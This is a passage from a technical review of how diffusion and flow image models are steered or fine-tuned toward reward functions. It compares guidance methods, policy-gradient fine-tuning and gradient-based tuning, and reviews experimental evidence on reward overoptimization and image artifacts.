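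so the exact guidance is the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{r(x_0)/\beta} \mid x_t]$. This averages over the rewards of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. DPS-style guidance uses the reward of their average instead, $r(\hat{x}_0)/\beta$. For Gaussian data and a linear reward, the two expressions differ by a term that doesn't depend on $x_t$, so their gradients agree and the shortcut is exact.

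With other data, it can go badly wrong. Suppose there are only two clean images, at $-1$ and $1$, and the reward is $r(x) = 1 - x^2$. Both images have a reward of 0, so exact guidance does nothing. But the look-ahead estimate is a blend of the two, and the reward is highest at 0, halfway between them, so DPS-style guidance pushes the sample toward that midpoint. Guo and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because the midpoint is in the same flat subspace as the two images. A preference model that gave blurry pictures high scores could cause the same problem early in sampling, when the estimates are blurry.

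DPS is also sensitive to the size and number of its steps. In *DiffRGD*, Liao, Peng and colleagues (2026) reimplemented DPS and several later methods and tested them on 150 photographs of faces. When they cut the sampling steps from 1,000 to 100, DPS's PSNR for removing motion blur, a measure of how closely the pixels match the original, fell from 24.5 to 20.6 decibels. According to He and colleagues, DPS and its successors need finely tuned step sizes, many steps or repeated re-noising to keep the guidance from damaging the result.

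Inverse problems such as image restoration are an easy test of naturalness. The original photograph satisfies the constraint almost perfectly, so the same image can satisfy the objective and be likely under the prior. Matching a reference face is similar, since real photographs of that person exist. But the image a preference model scores highest may not look like any photograph, so good restoration results are only weak evidence that reward-optimized images will stay natural.

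An earlier method from Chung and colleagues (2022) added an explicit manifold constraint. According to Shankar and colleagues, the method relied on a proof that gradients of a squared-error loss, taken through the denoiser, are tangent to the data manifold. They say the proof implicitly assumed that the manifold is flat. Guo and colleagues write that neither this paper nor the DPS paper formally proves manifold preservation.

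### Moving the clean estimate instead

He and colleagues trace DPS's problems to steps that move $x_t$ off the shell where the denoiser is reliable. Their method, Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion (MPGD), leaves $x_t$ alone and changes the look-ahead estimate:

$$\hat{x}_0 \leftarrow \hat{x}_0 - c_t\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_0} L(\hat{x}_0), \qquad x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\hat{\varepsilon},$$

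where $L$ is the loss, $c_t$ a step size and $\hat{\varepsilon}$ the noise that the network finds in $x_t$. The next noisy image thus combines a changed clean part with unchanged noise. If the clean part moves along a flat surface, its distance from the surface stays the same, and the noise alone puts $x_{t-1}$ at the right distance for the next shell. He and colleagues prove this for a perfect denoiser, a flat surface and a gradient that lies in the tangent directions.

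The last condition is demanding. MPGD never differentiates through the denoiser, which saves time and memory but loses the covariance filter that made Guo and colleagues' guidance safe. Without further correction, MPGD adds the loss's raw gradient to the clean estimate. Guo and colleagues implemented naive guidance the same way in their simulation, apart from the weighting.

MPGD uses an autoencoder in place of the missing filter. One version, MPGD-AE, encodes and decodes $\hat{x}_0$ before computing the loss, so the gradient passes back through the autoencoder. Another version takes the gradient step on the autoencoder's latent code. The proof that these gradients are tangent to the data manifold assumes a perfect autoencoder, as does the claim about latent models.

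In the face-matching experiment described earlier, MPGD-AE had a KID of 0.0467, hardly better than raw pixel steps, even though the theorem covers this method. FreeDoM, which differentiates through the denoiser as DPS does, had a KID of 0.0452 and a face mismatch of 0.569, both close to the results for steps on a code. The denoiser therefore filtered the gradient about as well as the autoencoder did, but FreeDoM took 10.7 seconds per image instead of 6.9.

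Set beside the other methods' results, the style experiment on Stable Diffusion looks more like a trade-off than a victory for manifold preservation.

| Method | Style mismatch | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 761.0 | 31.61 |
| FreeDoM | 498.8 | 30.14 |
| MPGD | 441.0 | 26.61 |
| LGD-MC | 404.0 | 21.16 |

Across the methods, a closer match to the style came with a weaker match to the prompt. He et al. describe MPGD as the sweet spot, but someone who cared more about the prompt would choose FreeDoM.

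Restoration results differ across papers. He et al. found that all versions of MPGD clearly beat DPS at enlarging small photographs of faces, over a range of step counts. In Liao et al.'s reimplementation with 1,000 steps, MPGD was worse than DPS on all four restoration tasks. For enlargement, its FID was 101.5, compared with 80.1 for DPS. With 100 steps, MPGD had better pixel accuracy than DPS on both deblurring tasks. MPGD's advantage is probably its robustness when there are few steps. With many steps, the sampler probably has time to repair the errors DPS introduces. None of these experiments used a reward trained on human preferences.

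### Projecting onto tangent directions

Real image surfaces are presumably curved, so proofs for flat surfaces don't cover them. Shankar and colleagues partly address this. Like Kharitenko and colleagues, they prove that the denoiser approaches exact projection onto the surface as the noise vanishes, even if the surface is curved. They also show that if the look-ahead estimate is exactly the nearest point on the surface, the gradient of any differentiable loss with respect to $x_t$ is tangent to the surface at that point.

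The second result follows from the Jacobian of the nearest-point map. When $x_t$ moves a little, its nearest point can only slide along the surface, so every column of the Jacobian is a tangent direction. The Jacobian is also symmetric, so multiplying a gradient by the Jacobian's transpose gives a tangent vector. This holds for any differentiable loss, so it would cover a loss from a preference model as well as a squared error.

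One stated assumption is that, around every point, the surface coincides with its tangent plane out to some distance. This is stronger than the result needs. Taken literally, it would make a connected surface flat everywhere, so it has to mean that the plane is a good approximation. A more serious restriction is that the projection is exact only in the limit of low noise, whereas guidance acts at every noise level.

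To check this, they measured the angle between the gradient and the look-ahead estimate on a table of census data, and found it close to 90 degrees even at high noise. This is weak evidence because the estimate is a position, and a position vector need not be perpendicular to the surface. Two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are also usually nearly perpendicular.

Their experiments used only tables, not images, but one result suggests that tangent guidance can still distort the distribution of samples. They asked for rows that either fell within a numerical range or belonged to a category. On a dataset called Default, their method, Harpoon, broke the constraint in 4% of rows, while two other generators broke it in 23% and 24%. However, Harpoon's fidelity score was only 0.65, compared with 0.88 and 0.90 for the others. They suspect that the gradient favoured one way of satisfying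 the constraint and skewed the samples toward it, which a tangent push can do without leaving the surface.

A different approach is to estimate the tangent directions from data. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *ManifoldGD*, do this for dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one. Their guidance pulls each sample toward a centroid $c$, the centre of a cluster of real images in the model's compressed code:

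$$g_{\text{mode}} = -\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\,(x_t - c).$$

At each step, the method takes real codes from the neighbourhood of the centroid, adds noise to match the current level, and finds those nearest to $x_t$. The leading eigenvectors of their covariance serve as tangent directions, with projector $P_T$. Subtracting the rest of the pull leaves

$$g_{\text{mode}} - (I - P_T)\,g_{\text{mode}} = P_T\,g_{\text{mode}}.$$

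Roy and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to this kind of projection, which is that strict projection can over-smooth the samples by keeping them from exploring valid parts of a curved surface that the flat local estimate misses. With 20 neighbours, the covariance has at most 19 directions with nonzero variance, and a strict projection discards everything else, including real detail that those neighbours happen not to share. At high noise, the neighbours are so noisy that the estimated directions are unreliable. Even a perfectly tangent step leaves a curved surface slightly. For example, a step of a tenth of a sphere's radius ends about 0.5% of the radius outside the sphere.

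Subtracting the whole normal part is the same as strict projection, as the equation shows, although the paper presents it as an alternative. The paper does soften the constraint by subtracting only some of the normal part, and by using a wide neighbourhood early in sampling and a narrower one later.

The measured benefit is small. In tests on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a classifier was trained on 10 generated images per class. Its accuracy on real images was 61.0% with centroids from ordinary k-means clustering and 63.3% with better-chosen centroids. Tangent projection raised it to 64.0%, and narrowing the neighbourhood over time raised it to 64.5%. Across the main comparisons, the full method also had a lower FID and more diverse samples than guidance without the projection, so over-smoothing did not dominate here.

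Stopping the guidance about halfway through the 50 sampling steps worked best. When it continued much longer, FID and accuracy got worse, even though the late guidance was also projected. The experiments used no reward model and instead guided samples toward a centroid of real images, which is a far safer target than a reward's maximum.

### Holding each step on a sphere

Liao and colleagues constrain the noise instead of estimating the data surface. At each step, the stochastic sampler draws

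$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t + \tau_t\,\rho\,v,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the mean predicted by the model, $\tau_t$ is the scale of the injected noise, $v$ is a random direction and $\rho$ is a random length. For Gaussian noise in $n$ dimensions, $\rho$ is independent of $v$ and almost always close to $\sqrt{n}$. DiffRGD draws both, then keeps $\rho$ and changes only $v$. It computes the loss's gradient through the look-ahead estimate, removes the part that points toward or away from $\mu_t$, takes a step, and rescales the result to the original length. It usually does this three times per sampling step. Liao and colleagues prove that with small enough steps, the repeated updates converge to a point where the loss has no slope along the sphere.

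They say that this keeps the sample within the original Gaussian distribution. It preserves the distribution of lengths, but the direction is no longer random because the loss determines it. For a 256-by-256 colour image, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 443. An ordinary draw moves about one standard deviation along any direction fixed in advance, whereas a point on the sphere can be as far as 443 standard deviations along the direction that most increases the reward. Noise optimization with a penalty on the norm has the same loophole, but here it recurs at every step.

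An older method, DSG, uses a sphere of fixed radius. Liao and colleagues criticize it for not preserving the Gaussian, but the random radius varies by only about 0.7 around 443, so fixing the radius can't explain much of the difference between DSG and DiffRGD. DiffRGD's small repeated steps from a random starting direction seem a more likely reason for its better results.

Both methods degrade under strong guidance. Liao and colleagues guided 100 faces to match segmentation maps, which mark where the eyes, hair and other parts should be. They measured the match by how much the requested and generated regions overlapped.

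| Method | Guidance strength | Overlap (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.05 | 0.53 | 95.7 |
| DSG | 0.1 | 0.76 | 110.0 |
| DSG | 0.2 | 0.90 | 157.8 |
| DSG | 0.3 | 0.93 | 248.8 |
| DiffRGD | 10 | 0.74 | 80.7 |
| DiffRGD | 30 | 0.82 | 89.0 |
| DiffRGD | 50 | 0.84 | 93.5 |
| DiffRGD | 100 | 0.86 | 108.3 |

The two methods' strength scales aren't comparable, so their trade-offs are better compared at similar overlap. At an overlap of about 0.75, DiffRGD's FID is 29 points lower than DSG's. FID worsens with every increase in strength for both methods, and DSG's more than doubles even though its samples never leave their spheres. FID computed from 100 images is noisy, but an increase that large is hard to dismiss.

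On the other tasks, DiffRGD mostly beat the earlier methods. Its FID for filling in missing pixels was 21.9, against 42.7 for DPS. ADMMDiff, another constrained method, removed motion blur more accurately than DiffRGD. With sketch guidance, the unconstrained FreeDoM had a better FID than DSG, 101.9 against 107.0, so a spherical constraint doesn't always help. These tests covered restoration and matching to sketches, segmentation maps and reference faces, but didn't use preference models.

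These papers use "tangent" in different senses, which is part of the difficulty. A data surface of a few hundred dimensions has a few hundred tangent directions, but a sphere in $n$ dimensions has $n - 1$, so removing the radial part of a gradient leaves nearly all of it, including most possible patterns of grain. Cho, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, go further and, without using a reward, amplify every part of the ordinary sampling step that is perpendicular to the current noisy image. They prove that, to a first approximation, this moves samples toward higher density under the model, but the blank and cartoon-like images of highest density showed that higher density isn't the same as naturalness.

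### Evidence from classifier-free guidance

People have used classifier-free guidance at high strength far more than any reward gradient. *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when this guidance is too strong, colours oversaturate, textures look unnatural, and eventually the structure of the picture collapses. The paper attributes these failures to samples leaving the high-density region around the data.

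They write the guided score as $s^u + u$, where $s^u$ is the score without the caption, and choose $u$ to minimize

$$\frac{1}{2}\,u^\top Q\,u - w\,u^\top(s^c - s^u),$$

where $s^c$ is the score with the caption and $Q$ sets the cost of moving in each direction. The solution is $u = w\,Q^{-1}(s^c - s^u)$. If $Q$ is the identity, every direction costs the same, and this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. In their account, CFG++, a 2024 method motivated by the same kind of drift, corresponds to an extra cost on movement toward or away from the origin. Their own method, MOG, puts the extra cost on movement along $s^u$, which they treat as perpendicular to the surface of noisy data. At their setting, it divides the guidance in that direction by ten and leaves the rest unchanged.

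On a toy spiral, where the distance to the surface is measurable, ordinary guidance took a shortcut across the gap between the arms. Strict projection stayed much closer to the spiral but progressed slowly because it discarded useful parts of the push. MOG avoids this problem, which is separate from over-smoothing, by damping the normal part of the push instead of deleting it. But MOG damps only one of the thousands of normal directions, the one in which the current sample is displaced, so guidance can still push the sample off the surface along any of the others.

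Geometry may not be the whole explanation either. In the analysis described earlier, Luo, Yao and Li argue that strong guidance activates errors in the score that were harmless under ordinary sampling. If they are right, a better direction will help only as long as the samples stay where the network is accurate. A variant of MOG also limits the amount of guidance by keeping its size at a fixed multiple of the model's own score. This work uses HPSv2, a preference model, only to grade the finished images, so the experiments don't test what happens when a preference model supplies the gradient.

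## Policy-gradient fine-tuning

Unlike guidance and noise optimization, fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so every later image comes from the modified model. In policy-gradient fine-tuning, the model generates images, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward function can be any program that returns a number, because the method never differentiates it.

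### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Making a good image more likely seems to require its probability, which is intractable to compute exactly for a diffusion model. Black and colleagues get around this with denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as a separate decision. In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the state is the noisy image $x_t$ with its prompt $c$ and step number, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The policy is the stochastic sampler's own step,

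$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \tau_t^2 I\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mu_\theta$ is the mean it predicts and $\tau_t$ is the scale of the injected noise. The reward $r(x_0, c)$ arrives only at the end.

Each step is a Gaussian, so its probability is easy to compute. The log-probability of a whole run is the sum over its steps, and the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ then gives the gradient of the expected reward:

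$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)] = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

If $z_t$ is the noise drawn at a step, so that $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + \tau_t z_t$, each term of the sum is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = \frac{1}{\tau_t}\left(\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} z_t.$$

The update therefore shifts the predicted mean toward whatever noise the sampler drew in runs that scored well. In practice, DDPO replaces the reward with an advantage $A$, which it calculates by subtracting the prompt's running average reward and dividing by the running standard deviation. For images that score below average, the update then shifts the predicted mean away from their noise.

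The gradient formula is valid only for images generated with the current weights. To make several updates from one batch, DDPO uses the ratio $\rho_t = p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)/p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$, where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the weights that generated the batch, and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\right].$$

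A step stops contributing once its ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$ for an image with a positive advantage, or falls below $1-\epsilon$ for one with a negative advantage. Black and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$. Each round generates 256 images, with 50 steps per image, and makes four updates.

### The group-relative version for flow models

Flow-matching models usually sample deterministically, which leaves no random noise to reinforce. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) replaces their sampler with a stochastic one that has the same distribution at every noise level. Write the noisy image as $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\varepsilon$ and the network's velocity as $v_\theta$. In the form that *Flow-DPPO* (2026) gives, a step of size $h$ is

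$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta - \frac{h\,\tau_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\varepsilon + \tau_t\sqrt{h}\,z, \qquad \hat\varepsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta, \qquad \tau_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}.$$

*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) identifies $\hat\varepsilon$ as the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$. The step removes slightly more of that noise than the deterministic sampler would, then adds fresh noise. The constant $a$ controls how much fresh noise it adds.

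The "GRPO" in the name stands for group relative policy optimization, a method first used on language models. The model generates a group of $G$ images for one prompt, and each image's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The rest of the method uses the same clipped objective, averaged over the group, usually with a KL penalty. To save time, training uses only 10 denoising steps per image. Liu, He and Li (2026) report in their survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, that Flow-GRPO raised accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval and from 59% to 92% on text rendering.

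Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in reward count as much as a large one. Two images with rewards of 0.2 and 0.9 get advantages of $-1$ and $1$, and so do two images with rewards of 0.80 and 0.81. Once a model does well on a prompt, differences that reflect only errors in the reward can influence training as strongly as real failures did earlier.

### Why the images might stay natural

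There are two reasons to expect policy gradients to stay near the manifold. They never use the reward's gradient, which is the standard tool for finding adversarial patterns, and they learn only from images the model itself produced. In line with the first reason, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) hypothesize in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that direct access to the reward's gradient makes methods more prone to reward hacking.

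But a policy gradient still estimates the reward's slope. Let $V(x)$ be the expected final reward if sampling continues from $x$. For Gaussian noise,

$$\frac{1}{\tau_t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_t\,V(\mu_\theta + \tau_t z_t)\big] = \nabla_{\mu_\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(\mu_\theta + \tau_t z_t)\big].$$

The update measures the left side, and the right side is the slope of the expected reward with respect to the predicted mean. The identity holds even if the reward has no gradient, because averaging over the noise smooths the reward. If the reward has a gradient, differentiating through the same stochastic sampler would give the same average update, apart from clipping and rescaling.

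The policy-gradient estimate differs in having much more random error. With a few hundred images per round, it can reliably detect only features that explain a noticeable share of the variance in reward. This protects against patterns that ordinary samples hardly ever contain, but not against everything off the manifold. In the two-direction Gaussian, the reward's variance is $g^\top\Sigma g = 1 + 1$, so the off-manifold direction explains half of it and would be as easy to detect as the tangent one. If the reward's slope in the off-manifold direction were 2 instead of 20, that share would drop to 1%.

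Learning from the model's own images also carries a risk, because the updates push the model away from some of them. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so some are negative unless all are zero, and moving away from one plausible image need not lead to another. The negative updates are explicit in a related method, AWM. According to Liu and colleagues, its developers proved that DDPO's objective is equivalent to ordinary denoising training with noisy targets, and AWM multiplies the usual training loss on each generated image by its advantage. When the advantage is negative, minimizing that loss increases the squared prediction error, which has no upper limit.

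### How small shifts accumulate

Only the first round's images come from the prior. Later images come from a model already changed by training, and the clipped ratio compares each update with the model that generated the latest batch, not the pretrained one. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that if the model generates new images for every update, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect. Liu and colleagues describe another weakness. During Flow-GRPO training, the average ratio drifts below 1, so fewer good images would reach the upper limit where clipping takes effect. GRPO-Guard tries to correct this.

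An idealized version shows how far cautious steps can go. Suppose each round finds the best compromise between the reward and staying close to the previous round's model. By the earlier derivation of the KL-penalized optimum, the round multiplies the current distribution by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales it, where a small $\eta$ means a cautious step. After $K$ rounds,

$$p_K(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{K\eta\, r(x)},$$

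which is the reward-tilted prior with $\beta = 1/(K\eta)$. In the two-direction Gaussian with $\eta = 0.1$, one round moves the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation in each direction, and 100 rounds move it by 10. The KL divergence between consecutive rounds is 0.01, which adds up to 1 over the whole run, but the divergence from the prior is 100.

The shift can also accelerate. Let the reward be $r = y^2/2$, where $y$ is the off-manifold coordinate, so that it rises with the amount of grain, roughly as file size does. Each round multiplies the distribution by $e^{r}$. The prior's standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to an inverse variance of 400, and each round subtracts 1 from it. The standard deviation takes 300 rounds to double to 0.1 but only another 99 to reach 1, because selection has a larger effect when the samples vary more in grain.

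Real networks won't follow these equations exactly, but fine-tuning also removes the correction that protects guided samples. Guidance leaves the denoiser unchanged, so later denoising steps partly correct each push toward higher reward. Fine-tuning changes the denoiser itself at every step, including the last, and DDPO's objective contains no real images that would restore it.

The changes also spread to prompts outside the training set. When Black and colleagues tuned a model for the aesthetic score on 45 common animals, the score also rose for 38 other animals and, to a lesser degree, for 50 ordinary objects such as toasters. Transfer between prompts also helped in another experiment, where the pretrained model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would have provided almost nothing to reinforce, but training on many animals and activities together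 made such prompts learnable. Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like or artistic, although the reward measured only how well a language model's description of the image matched the prompt.

Black and colleagues saw errors compound in a simpler method that repeatedly retrains the model on its own best images. When they trained only the prediction that uses the caption, performance deteriorated rapidly after the first round. They suspect that each update disrupted the strength of classifier-free guidance, which degraded the images used for training in the next round. Training on the guided prediction solved the problem, making no difference after one round but becoming essential in later rounds.

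The clearest failure is DDPO's 2023 run with JPEG file size as the reward. The noisy animals described earlier were an intermediate stage. With further training, the images lost all recognizable content and became high-frequency noise. DDPO had no access to a gradient of the file size, so this kind of failure doesn't require one. The run had no KL penalty. For the published pictures, Black and colleagues hand-picked the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate.

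File size is an extreme case because noise makes image files larger. Optimizing for ImageReward did milder damage. Black and colleagues trained one model on four prompts with this reward and tracked the aesthetic score as a held-out check. The score fell within 25,000 reward evaluations for "four wolves in the park", but they judged the overoptimization to be neither severe nor unreasonably fast. A learned reward can also fail without noise, as when a model prompted for a certain number of animals produced text resembling the number instead.

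### Comparisons with gradient-based tuning

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues tested their hypothesis on a much larger scale, tuning Stable Diffusion v2 for ImageReward on about 1.5 million user prompts. They compared a policy gradient like DDPO's with DRaFT and ReFL, which backpropagate the reward's gradient into the weights, and with two methods that retrain the model on generated images. For the human ranking, five raters judged each comparison of images, across 400 prompts.

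| Method | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score (held out) | Human preference rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score, but people ranked it fourth, and its images were over-detailed and contained high-frequency noise. This is clear reward hacking, but ReFL also pushed the reward much further, so the result doesn't show that reward gradients do worse than policy gradients at the same reward. DRaFT is a better comparison because it reached nearly the same ImageReward score as the policy gradient. Its held-out aesthetic score fell below the pretrained model's, while the policy gradient's rose.

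That comparison also has a confounder. Unlike the DRaFT run, the policy-gradient run combined reward optimization with continued denoising training on 12 million real images that the aesthetic predictor had rated highly. This extra training probably helped the held-out score. It also helped keep the images natural. When Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues removed it, their policy-gradient method became prone to grainy artifacts and less realistic images. The results are consistent with their hypothesis but don't isolate the effect of gradient access.

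The two retraining methods offer better evidence about accumulating shifts. Reward-weighted training drew all its images from the original model and came second. RAFT drew them from the latest version, kept only the best one in 24, and eventually diverged. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues attribute the divergence to RAFT's reliance on its own outputs, which became less varied, although its stricter selection may also have contributed.

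The policy gradient also narrowed the prior in a way that isn't visible in any single image. Training for ImageReward alone moved the skin tones in generated portraits further from an even spread over four categories, increasing the distance from 0.567 to 0.659.

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared DDPO, AlignProp (which uses the reward's gradient) and their own method, TDPO, at the same reward. They used each method to tune Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the 45 animals until the displayed images had aesthetic scores of about 7. AlignProp gave every animal the same painting style. DDPO's images looked like photographs, but they had similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish".

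DDPO therefore stayed closer to photographs but still lost much of the prior's variety. Grass is common in animal photographs generally but unlikely behind a shark, so these images fit the prior as a whole better than they fit their prompts. The pictures all came from one random seed, so they are illustrations more than measurements. The quantitative evidence is a set of curves plotting held-out rewards against the training reward, in which TDPO did better than both DDPO and AlignProp. DDPO learned faster but overoptimized more with 100 updates per round than with two, though the two versions also used different learning rates.

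Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute overoptimization partly to DDPO's use of one final reward for every denoising step. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) makes a similar argument and lists repetitive structures and over-amplified local patterns among the symptoms. TDPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from the noisy image $x_t$, and uses the difference

$$r(x_0,c) - \hat r(x_t,c)$$

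in each step's update. However, the subtracted prediction depends only on $x_t$, not on the noise drawn next. Its average contribution to the gradient is therefore zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x_t,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\big|\,x_t\big] = \hat r(x_t,c)\,\nabla_\theta \!\int\! p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,dx_{t-1} = 0.$$

As written, TDPO pursues the same objective as DDPO with less random error. Its advantage probably comes from steadier updates or from updating after each denoising step. A stronger version, TDPO-R, improved the held-out scores further by periodically resetting the critic's active neurons. Resetting the inactive neurons made overoptimization worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues interpret the inactive neurons as a form of regularization, but why they would have this effect is still unclear.

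### Artifacts that the rewards miss

Even stable training leaves a model with flaws that the reward doesn't detect. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Hong, Kao, Zhou and Hsieh trained the same generator with different rewards and compared the failures. The rewards were HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. The generator, Janus-Pro, produces an image as a sequence of tokens and has no denoiser, so the results are better evidence about the rewards than about a diffusion prior.

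HPS led to vivid, oversaturated colours, and the run's metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 of the planned 3,000 steps. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre. Structural errors appeared under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To test whether the rewards could detect such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean image and one containing artifacts for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance, and the aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%. ImageReward was the best existing model at 68%, with ties counting as half.

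Their remedy is an additional reward called ArtifactReward. They show an image to Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, and ask whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images, and with the refined question the model chose correctly in 80% of the pairs. GPT-4o then rated the realism of images from models trained with and without this reward.

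| Training reward | Small model | Small model with ArtifactReward | Large model | Large model with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case. Without it, the other rewards made images less realistic only in some cases. They all raised realism on the small model, which has about a billion parameters, but HPS and Grounding DINO lowered it on the seven-billion-parameter model. One explanation is that the weaker model had more faults for the rewards to correct.

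The remedy also lowered the aesthetic rating in the small HPS run, from 0.612 to 0.547, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. ArtifactReward is itself a learned score and is wrong on about a fifth of the pairs, so longer training could presumably exploit it as well.

A diffusion prior doesn't seem to prevent these problems. Liu and colleagues describe a similar pattern late in the training of diffusion and flow models, where rewards keep rising while artifacts appear, colours oversaturate and styles become monotonous.

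### Training with noise, generating without it

Policy-gradient training needs a stochastic sampler, but people usually generate images with a deterministic one. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, examine whether this mismatch matters. They describe both samplers with one equation,

$$dx = \left[f(t)\,x - \frac{1+\eta^2}{2}\,g^2(t)\,s_\theta(x,t)\right]dt + \eta\, g(t)\,d\bar W_t,$$

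where $s_\theta$ is the network's score and $\eta$ now sets the amount of injected noise. Setting $\eta$ to 0 or 1 recovers the deterministic and stochastic samplers introduced earlier, which agree when the score is exact. Fine-tuning breaks this agreement because it adjusts the network only to make the final images score well at one value of $\eta$. Nothing requires $s_\theta$ to remain the score of the noisy images in between.

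In their one-dimensional example, the prior is a standard Gaussian and the reward is $-(x-1)^2$, so training moves the mean from 0 toward 1. With $\eta = 1$ and a final time of $T = 10$, their formulas give the deterministic sampler a mean about 9% lower than the stochastic sampler's, so its samples stay slightly closer to the prior. For general networks, they prove only that the distance between the two output distributions is at most the product of an unspecified constant, $\max(\eta, \eta^2)$, and a factor for the size of the score. This bound is too loose to predict what a real model will do.

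They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 using DDPO with PickScore as the reward and $\eta = 1.2$, and every 200 steps they compared the rewards of images sampled stochastically and deterministically.

| Training step | ImageReward gap | Aesthetic Score gap | PickScore gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| 400 | 0.102 | 0.078 | 0.167 |
| 800 | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.178 |
| 1,200 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.129 |
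| 1,400 | 0.020 | −0.010 | 0.090 |
| 1,476 (collapse) | 0.564 | 0.685 | 0.907 |

The samplers already differed before training, probably because they take finite steps and use classifier-free guidance. For the two held-out rewards, the gap then shrank almost to zero. It widened abruptly only when the rewards collapsed, so the small gap at step 1,400 did not predict the collapse 76 steps later. As measured by rewards, switching to deterministic generation adds little drift while training is going well. But equal rewards don't imply equally natural images, and Sheng and colleagues give an example in which the two samplers have nearly the same mean but different distributions.

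The training noise may do more harm through its effect on the reward. Liu and colleagues describe a sampler called CPS, whose developers argue that stochastic sampling leaves noise in the training images and that reward models can score it as fine detail. The Flow-GRPO step makes this plausible. If the last of ten equal steps starts at $t = 0.1$ and still injects noise, that noise has a standard deviation of about $0.1a$ in every value, and no later step removes it. Training could then reinforce grain that the prior never contained. CPS reduces the excess noise while keeping enough randomness to explore. *Neighbor GRPO* avoids injecting noise by varying the starting noise and sampling deterministically during training as well.

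## Fine-tuning with reward gradients and with preference pairs

Policy gradient methods estimate the reward's gradient from random trials. Most learned rewards are neural networks, though, so their gradient can be computed exactly. In 2023 several groups began backpropagating this gradient into the diffusion model's weights.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, which generates an image in 50 sampling steps, scores it, and backpropagates the score through all 50 steps to the weights. To save memory, it trains only LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to the frozen original weights. A variant called DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last $K$ steps. DRaFT-LV backpropagates through only one step, and re-noises and denoises the finished image a couple of times to get a steadier gradient.

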